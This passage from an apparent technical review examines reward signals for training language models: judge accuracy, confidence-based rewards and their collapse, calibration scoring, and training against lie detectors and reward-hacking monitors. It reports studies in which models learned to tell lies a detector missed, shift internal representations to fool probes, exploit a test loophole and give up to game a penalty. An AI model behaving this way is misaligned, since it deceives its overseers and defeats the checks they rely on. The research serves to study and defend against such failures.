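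A judge with high reward variance still needs to be accurate, because variance mainly determines how quickly training moves, while accuracy helps determine whether it improves the results. In a second experiment, with publicly available reward models, training on the highest-variance model raised that model's own score the most for every policy, but the reference score did not rise correspondingly because the model was inaccurate. If training with an imperfect judge continues long enough, the reference score levels off sooner and may fall.

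This may also explain an earlier, more puzzling result. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, found that small T5 language models learned best from reward models of moderate accuracy. On two of the three tasks, the more successful reward models gave more variable scores than the most accurate ones. However, the reward models used to evaluate the results were only 70% to 78% accurate, hardly better than the most accurate ones being tested, so the apparent advantage of moderate accuracy could be partly measurement error.

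### Where accuracy predicts the result

The evidence in favour of accuracy is strongest for best-of-N, where Razin and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate judge is always optimal. Real judges can make errors among the responses they rank highest, and Gui and colleagues checked how often these errors make selection worse. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks (general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following), giving 65 combinations, with sets of 32 responses per prompt from four language models. For each combination, they compared the share of correct answers among the four highest-scoring responses with the share among all 32.

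The top four were worse than average in only six combinations, all in coding. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at N = 32. With three others, any selection lowered accuracy. By N = 32, it was 17.1 points below random choice for InternLM2-7B, 16.5 for Starling-7B and 7.6 for Nemotron-340B.

Gui and colleagues then tested whether their measure of the top four could predict where a limit on N would help. They chose each limit on half of the data and tested it on the other half. Their measure had an AUROC of 0.983 and the judge's ordinary accuracy had an AUROC of 0.972, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only nine of the 130 tests showed a clear benefit, so the comparison could have missed a modest difference between the two measures. The spread of the top scores, which can be computed without knowing the correct answers, was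 a poor predictor, with an AUROC of 0.355.

The responses came from a benchmark in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), whose results suggest why accuracy did so well. Averaged over the five tasks, InternLM2-7B had an accuracy of 0.60 and Nemotron-340B had 0.61, in the middle of the field. On coding alone, however, their accuracies were 0.44 and 0.49, both below chance. An operator who looked only at the average would have missed this problem, but checking accuracy on coding would have revealed it without any special test of the top scores.

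Accuracy was less informative in one experiment with larger pools of 256 answers per problem. Gui and colleagues used the Tulu-3 8B reward model to score answers to mathematics problems. When the answers were paired with mismatched questions, the model's accuracy was 0.613 and best-of-N results showed no clear decline. With the answers alone, its accuracy was only slightly lower, at 0.581, but results peaked at N = 4 and had fallen by 6.0 percentage points at N = 256. The input format also differed between the two conditions, which may have caused the decline. The 65 combinations were tested only up to N = 32, so similar declines could occur at larger N.

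Results from other benchmarks also suggest that more accurate reward models do better in best-of-N. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that reward models with higher scores on its tests selected better answers in coding and mathematics. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts, mostly by testing whether they could pick the one correct response out of four. The models' scores correlated strongly with their best-of-N results.

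Malik and colleagues are more cautious about their benchmark's use for training, describing it as a helpful signal. They found that the policy could become much worse if it and the reward model came from different lines of models, so the benchmark's top reward model was not necessarily the best choice. This fits Razin and colleagues' proof that the best judge depends on the policy. Frick and colleagues trained language models with different reward models and had members of the public vote on the results. Among the top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench, an earlier benchmark, correlated negatively with the quality of the trained models.

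The choice of test prompts may explain part of the disagreement. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with training results and was much worse at predicting the best reward model for training than accuracy on prompts from the training set. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports a much higher correlation with both best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks do.

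Accuracy can also predict training results well when the judge has a narrow task. *RoboReward* (2026) trained models to score videos of simulated robots and found a strong positive correlation between the models' accuracy on held-out videos and how well the robots then learned. The simulator supplied the true reward, so this result doesn't depend on a learned reference, unlike most of the experiments with language models. Learned scores for partial progress also worked better in training than learned scores for success alone.

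## What happens when a model is rewarded for its own confidence?

A model rewarded for its own confidence usually improves at first and then gets worse, because training raises its confidence whether or not its answers are right. A better reward compares the model's stated confidence with whether its answer is correct, but this requires known correct answers and can fail in other ways.

### Why developers reward confidence

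Reinforcement learning on mathematics or code normally needs a reference answer or a set of tests for every problem, which someone has to write and check. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) points out that reliable answers become harder to obtain as models reach expert level. Other tasks, such as creative writing, have no answer key, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) notes. A reward model trained on preferences still needs human judgements. Rewarding confidence requires no reference answers, tests or human judgements, because the model already computes its token probabilities and measuring agreement between samples only takes more sampling.

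The approach assumes that confident answers are right more often than doubtful ones. It has had some success. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites TTRL, a method that rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority vote. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers from 66.4% to 85.2%.

He et al. compared five such rewards. In the formulas below, a response has T tokens, y_t is the token at position t, π_t is the model's probability distribution for that position, H is entropy, and U is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

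| Reward | Formula | What can raise it besides being right |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σ KL(U ‖ π_t) | Ruling out unlikely tokens more firmly |
| Token-level entropy | −(1/T) Σ H(π_t) | Adding predictable text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | (1/T) Σ log π_t(y_t) | Adding predictable text |
| Sequence probability | Π π_t(y_t) | Writing fewer tokens |
| Majority vote | 1 if the answer is the most common one among the samples, otherwise 0 | Giving the same answer every time |

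Sequence probability favours short responses because each extra token multiplies the product by a number below one. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token response scores 0.35 and a 100-token response scores 0.00003. The two entropy rewards average over tokens, so length alone doesn't lower them, but padding can raise them. Adding 50 fully predictable tokens to a 50-token response halves its average entropy.

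Self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, including the thousands that the model would almost never write. In a vocabulary of four tokens with probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, reducing the three small probabilities to 0.001 each lowers entropy by only 0.14 but raises self-certainty by 1.72. Majority vote ignores token probabilities, but it gives the maximum reward to a model that answers "7" to every question.

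### Five rewards on one model

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. With majority vote as the reward, the model at first did at least as well as one trained on the correct answers. Then its test accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. The votes also became less accurate.

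The researchers tuned the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples separately for each of the five rewards. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. When they combined the most stable settings, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

The rewards failed in different ways, mostly as their formulas would suggest. Sequence probability led to very short answers, and both entropy rewards led to repetition. With self-certainty and majority vote, performance declined slowly and didn't collapse within one pass. He and colleagues suggest that averaging the log-probability over tokens would probably reduce the bias towards short answers. But that average is the trajectory-level entropy reward, so the change may just replace short answers with repetition.

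The slow decline under self-certainty may not be typical. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 problems at a time. Rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. Majority vote helped only the models with extra mathematical pretraining. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions at first but collapsed after 500 steps, as it converged on a single output.

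To see how training affects the answer to a single problem, He and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the model on each of 25 random problems from MATH-500 for 100 rounds, with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. They tracked the greedy answer, which the model gives when it always picks the most probable next token. This answer went from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one. In the other 22, the model became more confident, but whether its answer was correct did not change.

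### The majority-vote update

A short derivation shows why training mostly strengthens the answer that is already ahead. Suppose that training maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy π_ref. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total, so r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must be the same for every response y. Rearranging gives

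π(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. With majority vote, r is 1 for responses that give the majority answer and 0 for the rest. If the majority answer starts with probability p, its new probability is

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each fully optimized round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). Suppose β = 1 and a wrong answer leads with a probability of 0.40, while the right answer has 0.35. The result of each round becomes the reference for the next.

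| Round | Leading wrong answer | Right answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The average reward equals the probability of the majority answer, so it rises from 0.40 to 0.93 while accuracy falls from 0.35 to 0.04. If the majority answer had been right, accuracy would also have risen to 0.93.

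He et al. prove that the majority answer's probability converges to 1 if that answer stays the majority and every update raises its probability. Real training is slower because each round takes one gradient step instead of going all the way to the optimum. A small group of samples will also sometimes have a different majority answer, especially when the top two answers have probabilities as close as 0.40 and 0.35.

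The KL penalty can stop the process if the reference remains the original model. With β = 1, the wrong answer's probability would then stop at 0.64. With β = 0.1, it would reach 0.9999, so the penalty has to be strong to make much difference. A strong penalty also limits the gains on problems where the majority is right.

### When errors cancel across problems

This derivation treats each problem separately, so it can't explain why training on some problems corrects the answers to others. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with majority vote for 20 steps and tested it on the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, none of which were in the training data. The majority answer was wrong on 66 of these problems before training and right on 13 of those 66 afterward. That is about three times as many changes as drawing new samples would produce by chance.

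He and colleagues saw the same effect in a more extreme form. They trained the model on six problems, one at a time, choosing problems where the highest-reward response was mostly wrong. The model began to correctly answer two other problems it had been getting wrong.

Wilson and colleagues explain this by looking at whole batches. All problems share the model's weights, and at typical batch sizes a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. Wrong labels therefore do little harm unless many of them push the weights in the same direction.

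For random errors, the effect is easy to calculate. If each 0-or-1 reward r flips with probability ε, its expected value becomes

(1 − ε)r + ε(1 − r) = ε + (1 − 2ε)r

The constant ε disappears when the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward. This leaves the correct update multiplied by 1 − 2ε, so 20% random errors shrink the expected step by 40% without changing its direction.

Wilson and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base by computing the update that each reward would produce from the same responses. They estimated the cosine between each expected update and the one from correct labels. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions, and a negative value means that the update points away from the correct one. (Estimates slightly above 1 are sampling error.)

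| Reward | Responses with the wrong reward | Cosine with the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Correct labels, flipped by response length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Correct labels, flipped at random | 30.8% | 1.036 |
| Correct labels, flipped by response length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Self-certainty | not applicable | 0.902 |

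The length rule marked the longest right responses as wrong and the shortest wrong responses as right. When both kinds of flipped label have an error rate of 20.4%, one trains the model in the correct direction and the other mostly doesn't. This is probably the clearest case of two equally accurate signals that differ under training, since the model, the responses and the error rate are the same.

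Majority vote behaved like the random flips. On all five models that Wilson and colleagues tested, the cosine similarity between its update and the correct update was indistinguishable from 1. Self-certainty did worse because it gives higher scores to the same kind of response on every problem. A version of self-certainty that controlled for length reached a cosine of 0.969 on this model but only 0.76 to 0.79 on two Llama models.

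Even so, correct labels gave better results. After 20 steps, the accuracy of the majority answer on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority vote and to 84.5% with correct labels. Each majority-vote update may point in nearly the right direction, but small errors can add up over many updates. Wilson and colleagues found that, over nine steps, the errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

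In longer runs, wrong votes do eventually harm training. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), the accuracy of the majority labels fell steadily before the model's performance collapsed, and masking the wrong labels kept training stable. This identifies a cause of the collapse, but developers can't use masking as a remedy unless they already know the correct answers.

### Why more problems can cause collapse

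With majority-vote rewards, adding training data can make training less safe, although more data usually makes it safer. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Training remained stable with 128 or fewer problems and collapsed with 512 or more. The model's results on competition problems improved even when it trained on 32 problems chosen because nearly all of its initial majority votes on them were wrong. He and colleagues suggest that small sets change the model only locally. After 600 steps, the model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from the original, in KL divergence, as the one trained on 32.

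Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a more specific explanation. In Ding's simplified model, every problem has two possible answers, plus and minus. The logit of plus on problem i is

z_i = u_i + λv

where u_i belongs to that problem alone, v is shared by all of them, and λ sets how strongly v affects each answer. In a language model, v could be a preference for a certain number or for short answers.

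Let p be the probability of plus on one problem. With three samples per vote, the average push on its logit is proportional to

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is positive when plus is the more likely answer and negative when minus is. Its size peaks when the leading answer has a probability of about 0.79 and then shrinks, because a more confident model has less left to change.

A shared bias grows when the model is uncertain about the problems and shrinks when it is confident. Suppose one problem has p = 0.60 and another has p = 0.40. Their pushes on v are +0.048 and −0.048, which cancel. If random noise then moves v slightly towards plus and the probabilities become 0.65 and 0.45, the pushes become +0.068 and −0.025, so v moves further towards plus. If the problems had started at 0.95 and 0.05, a similar nudge to 0.96 and 0.06 would have given pushes of +0.035 and −0.050, and v would have moved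 back.

Whether the bias takes over depends on a race. With N training problems, each problem's own parameter gets only 1/N of the training signal, so individual answers take longer to settle when N is large. The shared parameter gets the signal from all of them, however large N is. Ding derives the critical number of problems as

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln(F*/F₀))

where δ is the size of the initial random bias, F₀ is the size of the push at the starting confidence, and F* = 0.096 is its maximum. Simulations put the numerator at about 2.6. With λ = 0.1 and a starting confidence of 0.62, F₀ is 0.058 and the formula gives about 500 problems, close to the 536 in the simulations. Above the critical number, every problem ends with the same answer. The reward reaches its maximum, and accuracy falls to chance.

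Ding then used majority vote to train a small Transformer to compare the sums of two groups of three digits. In one version, the output design removed the shared direction, and no run collapsed. When Ding added a shared bias back, the network collapsed more often as the bias got stronger, until nearly every run collapsed. This is good evidence that a shared direction can cause the collapse, at least in a small network with two possible answers.

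Predicting which networks will collapse is harder. Predictions based on measurements taken before training ranked the risk fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.87, but underestimated how often collapse occurred. They were correct in 71% of cases, no more often than a rule that always predicted collapse.

Ding also tried a remedy based on the theory, a bonus for keeping the two answers equally common across the batch. The network stopped giving the same answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance because its answers followed another pattern unrelated to the task. Checking only whether the answers varied would not have revealed this failure.

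Ding's theory is consistent with the results of Wilson and colleagues, since in both, the shared part of the errors determines the outcome. Wilson and colleagues measured training over 20 steps, when that part was still small. The collapses in the larger models mostly came hundreds of steps later.

### Scoring confidence against the truth

The rewards so far never check whether an answer is right. When correct answers are available, developers can instead have the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 and score it against the outcome a, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The Brier score is the squared error (q − a)². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score is

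p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Once the model has chosen an answer, it controls only the first term, which is zero when q = p. An honest report therefore minimizes the expected penalty. Scores with this property are called proper scoring rules.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from a reward for correctness:

reward = a − (q − a)²

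The expected reward is p² − (q − p)², where p is the probability that the model's answer is right and q is the confidence it reports. If p is 0.7, a model that honestly reports 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, while one that reports 1 earns 0.40 and one that reports 0.5 earns 0.45. Because an honest model earns p² on average, it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward by averaging over many levels of risk tolerance. Suppose a gate accepts an answer when q exceeds a threshold t, and an accepted answer earns 2(1 − t) if right and loses 2t if wrong. The average payoff over all thresholds between 0 and 1 is 2qa − q², which equals the reward above. Training with this reward therefore trains the confidence for use at every threshold rather than for a particular gate.

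### When giving up pays

A proper scoring rule doesn't by itself encourage correct answers. If a model reports the true probability p that its answer is correct, its expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p), which is zero when the answer is certain to be wrong. A model can therefore get a perfect score by giving nonsense answers with zero confidence.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this and other schemes in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several passages. The researchers removed some of the passages, so some questions were much harder than others.

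| Reward | Expected reward if honest | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | p | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier | p² | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | p(2p − 1) | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Negative Brier only | −p(1 − p) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

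When the Brier penalty counts double, an honest attempt has a negative expected reward if p is below 0.5. The model does better by answering "Unknown" with zero confidence, for a reward of zero. With the log score, the break-even point is about 0.65. As this reasoning predicts, the relative losses were largest on the hard questions.

However, the theory doesn't predict the amount of damage well. On one mathematics dataset, doubling the Brier penalty barely changed accuracy, while on another it cut accuracy to almost zero even on easy problems, which the model could otherwise get right about half the time.

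The usual tests of a confidence signal would not reveal this problem. If "Unknown" counts as a wrong answer, giving it with zero confidence is perfectly calibrated and ranks it below every answer given with any confidence. A model that gives up too often can therefore have an excellent AUROC, so developers also have to check accuracy and coverage.

### How well truth-scored confidence works

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, again with some passages removed. They measured calibration error by grouping answers with similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The last two columns show averages over six datasets not used in training.

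| Reward in training | Confidence signal | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only | Token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Correctness only | Separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
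| Correctness minus Brier | Stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Adding the Brier term lowered the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point and nearly eliminated its calibration error on HotpotQA. The resulting confidence scores were slightly worse at ranking answers there than the token probability of the model trained without the term. That probability was badly calibrated, but recalibration could fix this without changing the ranking much. The stronger argument for the Brier term is that the AUROC of its confidence scores stayed almost the same on the other datasets, while that of token probability fell from 0.72 to 0.60.

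The results on mathematics were less impressive. Calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 and the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.47 to 0.67, but a separate classifier reached 0.78. A short round of supervised training before reinforcement learning also raised the AUROC of stated confidence to 0.78, but the model's accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. Damani and colleagues also found that the model could still be confident in several contradictory answers to the same question, especially on unfamiliar datasets.

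Better calibration doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence will better separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, saw this when they trained Qwen3-8B with the reward of Damani and colleagues. Calibration error fell, but AUROC, which measures that separation, did not rise. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, while average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

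Wang and colleagues trace the problem to how the model reports confidence before training. Qwen3-8B and two other models reported a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. The gradient for each confidence value is proportional to the probability that the model reports it, as it is for responses in the simple policy of Razin and colleagues. If the model reports 0.2 only once in 1,000 responses, the gradient for that value is at most 0.001, however well it would have scored. The model therefore mostly shifts between a few high values. Honest reporting is still the best policy under the reward, but training may never reach it.

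Wang and colleagues' remedy is a round of supervised training that exposes the model to the full range of confidence values. For each response, the target confidence is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the outcome of that response (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a question 30% of the time, the target is 0.65 for a right response and 0.15 for a wrong one. This training improved calibration and ranking for all five reinforcement-learning methods they tested, while accuracy stayed similar.

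Others change how the model reports its confidence. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a version of the Brier score to the probabilities of all the possible confidence tokens, so training doesn't depend on which one the model happens to write. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the reward of Damani and colleagues but also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, reserve two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and use their relative probability as the signal:

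c = π(high) / (π(high) + π(low))

This number can take any value between 0 and 1, and the model can learn it directly from the gradient of the squared error. In Fan and colleagues' experiments on mathematics and code, it spread over the whole range, whereas stated confidence took only a few values, which right and wrong answers shared. They report better accuracy and calibration than with stated confidence. But they trained the signal to be accurate rather than to resist attack, and it is a ratio of token probabilities, which an attacker with access to the model's gradients may be able to change.

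## What happens when a model is trained around a detector or a gate?

When developers train a model on a detector's output, the model may stop the behaviour the detector is meant to detect, or it may keep the behaviour and only lower the detector's score. Experiments have produced both results. The outcome depends on how the detector is used in training and how accurate it was beforehand.

When a developer uses a detector only to monitor a model's responses, its score doesn't affect the model's weights. But if the developer uses the score as a penalty, to label training examples or to remove flagged responses from the training data, training favours any change that lowers the score. A model can lower a lie detector's score by telling the truth or by writing lies that the detector misses, and training favours both equally if they score the same. Rewards based on a model's own confidence have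 a similar problem, although a detector at least starts with some information about the truth because it was trained on labelled examples.

### A lie detector that helps to label the data

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies a plausible way a detector could become part of training. Careful human review is expensive, so a company might pay for it on a few examples, train a lie detector on those, and use the detector to flag possible lies in the rest for cheaper reviewers.

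To simulate this, they built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 questions. Each question comes with background information, a truthful response and a deceptive response that contradicts the information. In one example, a finance chief asks whether anything has gone wrong with an app's recommendations, and the background information is that the app showed unsuitable content to children. They trained the detector, a simple probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, on 5% of the examples.

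On the remaining examples, simulated reviewers chose between the two responses. A lie that the detector missed was worth 2 to them, the truth was worth 1, and a lie that it caught was worth −1. If the detector catches a share t of lies, the average value of a lie is

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

This is less than 1 whenever t is above one third. A model that couldn't predict which lies the detector would catch should therefore do better by being honest, even with a mediocre detector.

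Cundy and Gleave then trained the model on the reviewers' choices in two ways. With DPO, the model learned from the dataset's fixed pairs. With GRPO, it wrote its own responses, and a reward model fitted to the reviewers' choices scored them. These are the results for three of the trained models, on 100 questions each.

| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Deceptive responses after training |
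|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Under GRPO, most responses were deceptive whenever the detector caught less than about 70% of lies. Since the break-even point is one third, this suggests that the model had learned to produce the kind of lie that the detector missed. Only the reward model scored its responses, so the detector influenced it indirectly. When Cundy and Gleave used a more powerful reward model, deception generally increased, presumably because the stronger reward model reproduced the detector's mistakes more faithfully.

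DPO kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. Cundy and Gleave attribute this to the source of the training samples. A model can discover what the detector misses if it writes several responses to each question and sees which ones score well. Training on one fixed pair per question gives it much less information about this. This explanation is plausible, but DPO and GRPO also differ in their loss functions and in whether they use a separate reward model, so the experiment doesn't isolate the source of the samples. DPO's deception rate also rose gradually as the detector got worse, roughly in line with how often the reviewers preferred lies. DPO may have been safer here because it was worse at optimizing the objective, which still rewarded undetected lies.

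Under GRPO, using a KL penalty to keep the model close to the original also reduced deception. When the detector caught about 68% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, but with a weak penalty about 90% of responses were undetected lies. When the detector caught about 91% of lies, the strength of the penalty mattered much less.

Those two detection rates came from the same kind of probe with different thresholds. The stricter threshold flagged one truthful response in 1,000, and the looser one flagged one in 100. AUROC is the same for both settings, so it could not have shown that one was much riskier than the other. A company trying to reduce false alarms would probably have picked the stricter threshold, which was the riskier one.

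Some of the evasion worked only against the threshold used in training. In the model that gave deceptive responses 93% of the time, nearly all the responses scored below that threshold, but many still scored well above truthful ones. A lower threshold would have caught many of those lies, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

The thresholds in this study are unlikely to carry over exactly to other systems. All the results come from one dataset and a fixed model of the reviewers. The language models had at most 8 billion parameters and had already been trained for honesty. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to allow more accurate detectors, but they also expect larger reward models to learn a detector's mistakes from fewer examples.

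### Accuracy before training

A detector's errors do less harm if they follow no pattern. Wong, Engels and Nanda showed this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let it pass the tests without solving them, and penalized it whenever a monitor flagged a response for using the loophole. The monitor was either a probe or a larger language model acting as a judge. Most runs still ended with the model exploiting the loophole.

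They compared these monitors with simulated ones that knew the truth but gave the wrong verdict at random. Passing the tests earned 3 points, code that compiled earned 0.5, and a flagged response lost 3. With a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time, the average rewards were

loophole: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.80

honest attempt: 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

The 0.35 is the model's success rate on the problems around when it usually discovered the loophole. By the same arithmetic, honest attempts get more reward on average if the monitor is right more than about 83% of the time. The simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. Wilson and colleagues' experiment with randomly flipped labels is consistent with this, since random errors weakened the training signal without changing its direction,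 whereas a real monitor's errors have a pattern that the model can learn.

Wong and colleagues tested four language models that were about equally accurate as judges on a fixed set of responses, but training with them gave different results. Qwen3-4B solved 19.4% of the test problems after training with GLM 5.1 as the judge, compared with 12.7% after training with Qwen3 235B. More capable judges tended to lose less accuracy during training, although four judges are too few to establish a rule. Letting the judges reason before giving a verdict helped Qwen3 235B but hurt GLM 5.1.

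The model evaded the probe in two stages. It first produced more of the responses that the probe already misjudged. Later its internal representations also changed, so the probe scored the same text lower than it would have using the original model's activations. The second stage is more worrying for safety because it could also affect other tools that read the model's internals, and nobody would see it in the responses.

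This change can occur even in runs that look successful. Wong and colleagues trained another probe on examples of the loophole from three earlier runs. It suppressed the cheating both when they repeated those runs and when they started new ones. The representations did not shift away from the probe in the repeated runs, but in the new runs they shifted about as much as they had with the ordinary probe. A developer who checked only the model's behaviour would have missed that the probe had become less reliable in the new runs.

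Weak or rare penalties failed to stop the cheating, while stronger ones suppressed it but led to larger shifts in the model's representations. With the strongest kind of penalty, 40% of runs ended with the model giving almost entirely wrong answers. When the detector was a probe, dropping flagged responses from training instead of penalizing them prevented the shift, but the model could still cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start. Easier problems also reduced cheating, because honest attempts succeeded more often. Without any monitor, the model learned to cheat in all runs on the hard problems but in only 60% of runs on the easy ones.

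Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to two other tasks. In a medical chat task, where the model could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, improved versions of the probe and the judge each cut this behaviour by more than 22 percentage points, with little or no loss of performance. In a biography-writing task, where the model could earn reward by adding false details, an improved judge eliminated the problem, but the best probe reduced it by only 9 points. That probe caught 68% of the bad examples in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged as the model changed.

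### Training that improved honesty

Updating the detector along with the model can make training against it much more effective. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probes as the only signal for improving behaviour, with a KL penalty to limit other changes. The training followed the probes' gradient directly, which puts more pressure on a probe than an occasional penalty does. With fixed probes, the model soon satisfied them completely but still complied with many harmful requests. When the researchers refitted the probes to the model's current activations after every step, harmful compliance fell substantially.

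The same method made Qwen3-14B more honest. On MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs, its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe per layer, 0.70 with a set of non-linear probes and 0.75 with a set of linear ones. The evaluation used only 100 prompts, so the difference between 0.70 and 0.75 may be noise, but the improvement over 0.47 is probably real. The model also challenged false premises that it had previously accepted. Its responses stayed coherent, and its performance on general tests barely changed.

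The results on harmful requests were more mixed. The models almost never refused outright. They often reinterpreted the request as something harmless, and many responses were disrupted text, especially from one of the two models tested. A probe for harmfulness can penalize a bad response, but it doesn't specify a good one. In another near-tie, a single linear probe and a set of 16 non-linear probes separated harmful from harmless text about equally well before training, but training with the set made the model less harmful than training with the single probe did.

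The researchers then fitted new probes to the trained models. The new dishonesty probes had AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 for the original model. The new harmfulness probes had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the two original models. The models therefore still represented the difference between honest and dishonest text. However, this test used a fixed set of labelled examples, so it doesn't show that a new probe would catch the lies the trained model itself still tells. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, had earlier found that retraining toxicity probes after optimization similarly recovered high detection accuracy.

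Training can also work with a fixed probe. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B to retract or correct its own false claims. When one probe flagged a claim as doubtful, the model proposed a retraction or correction, and other probes scored the proposal. The scoring probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model could not raise its reward by changing its representations. The researchers estimate that scoring the first 300 training steps with probes cost about $3,800, compared with about $344,000 for a large language model with web search.

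The whole system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model, but only 10 points of this reduction came from the trained model's ordinary answers. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections into the text while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more careful, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The model made almost as many checkable claims per answer after training as before (63.4 and 63.6), so the 10 points did not come from saying less. The language model that judged the final answers also supplied the labels for the probes, so any errors it makes consistently could have affected both the labels and the final judgments.

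| Study | How the detector enters training | Whose activations it reads | Detector updated? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cundy and Gleave | Labels for response pairs | Original model | No | Honest or evasive, depending on the conditions |
| Wong and colleagues, plain probe penalty | Penalty | Model in training | No | Mostly evasive |
| *Alignment via Training Against Probes* | Gradient of the probe's score | Model in training | No | Evasive |
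| *Alignment via Training Against Probes* | Gradient of the probe's score | Model in training | After every step | Less harmful, more honest |
| Prasad and colleagues | Reward for corrections | Frozen copy of the original | No | Fewer false claims |

No single condition in the table guarantees a good result. Having the detector read a frozen copy of the model prevents one kind of evasion, but Cundy and Gleave's detector read the original model, and the trained model could still evade it through its choice of words. Prasad and colleagues may have succeeded partly because they rewarded a narrow task, also checked whether each correction was clear and relevant, and stopped after 360 steps. They say more optimization could change the result. None of the successful studies shows how much more training the improvement would withstand.

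### When the operator wants the gate to abstain

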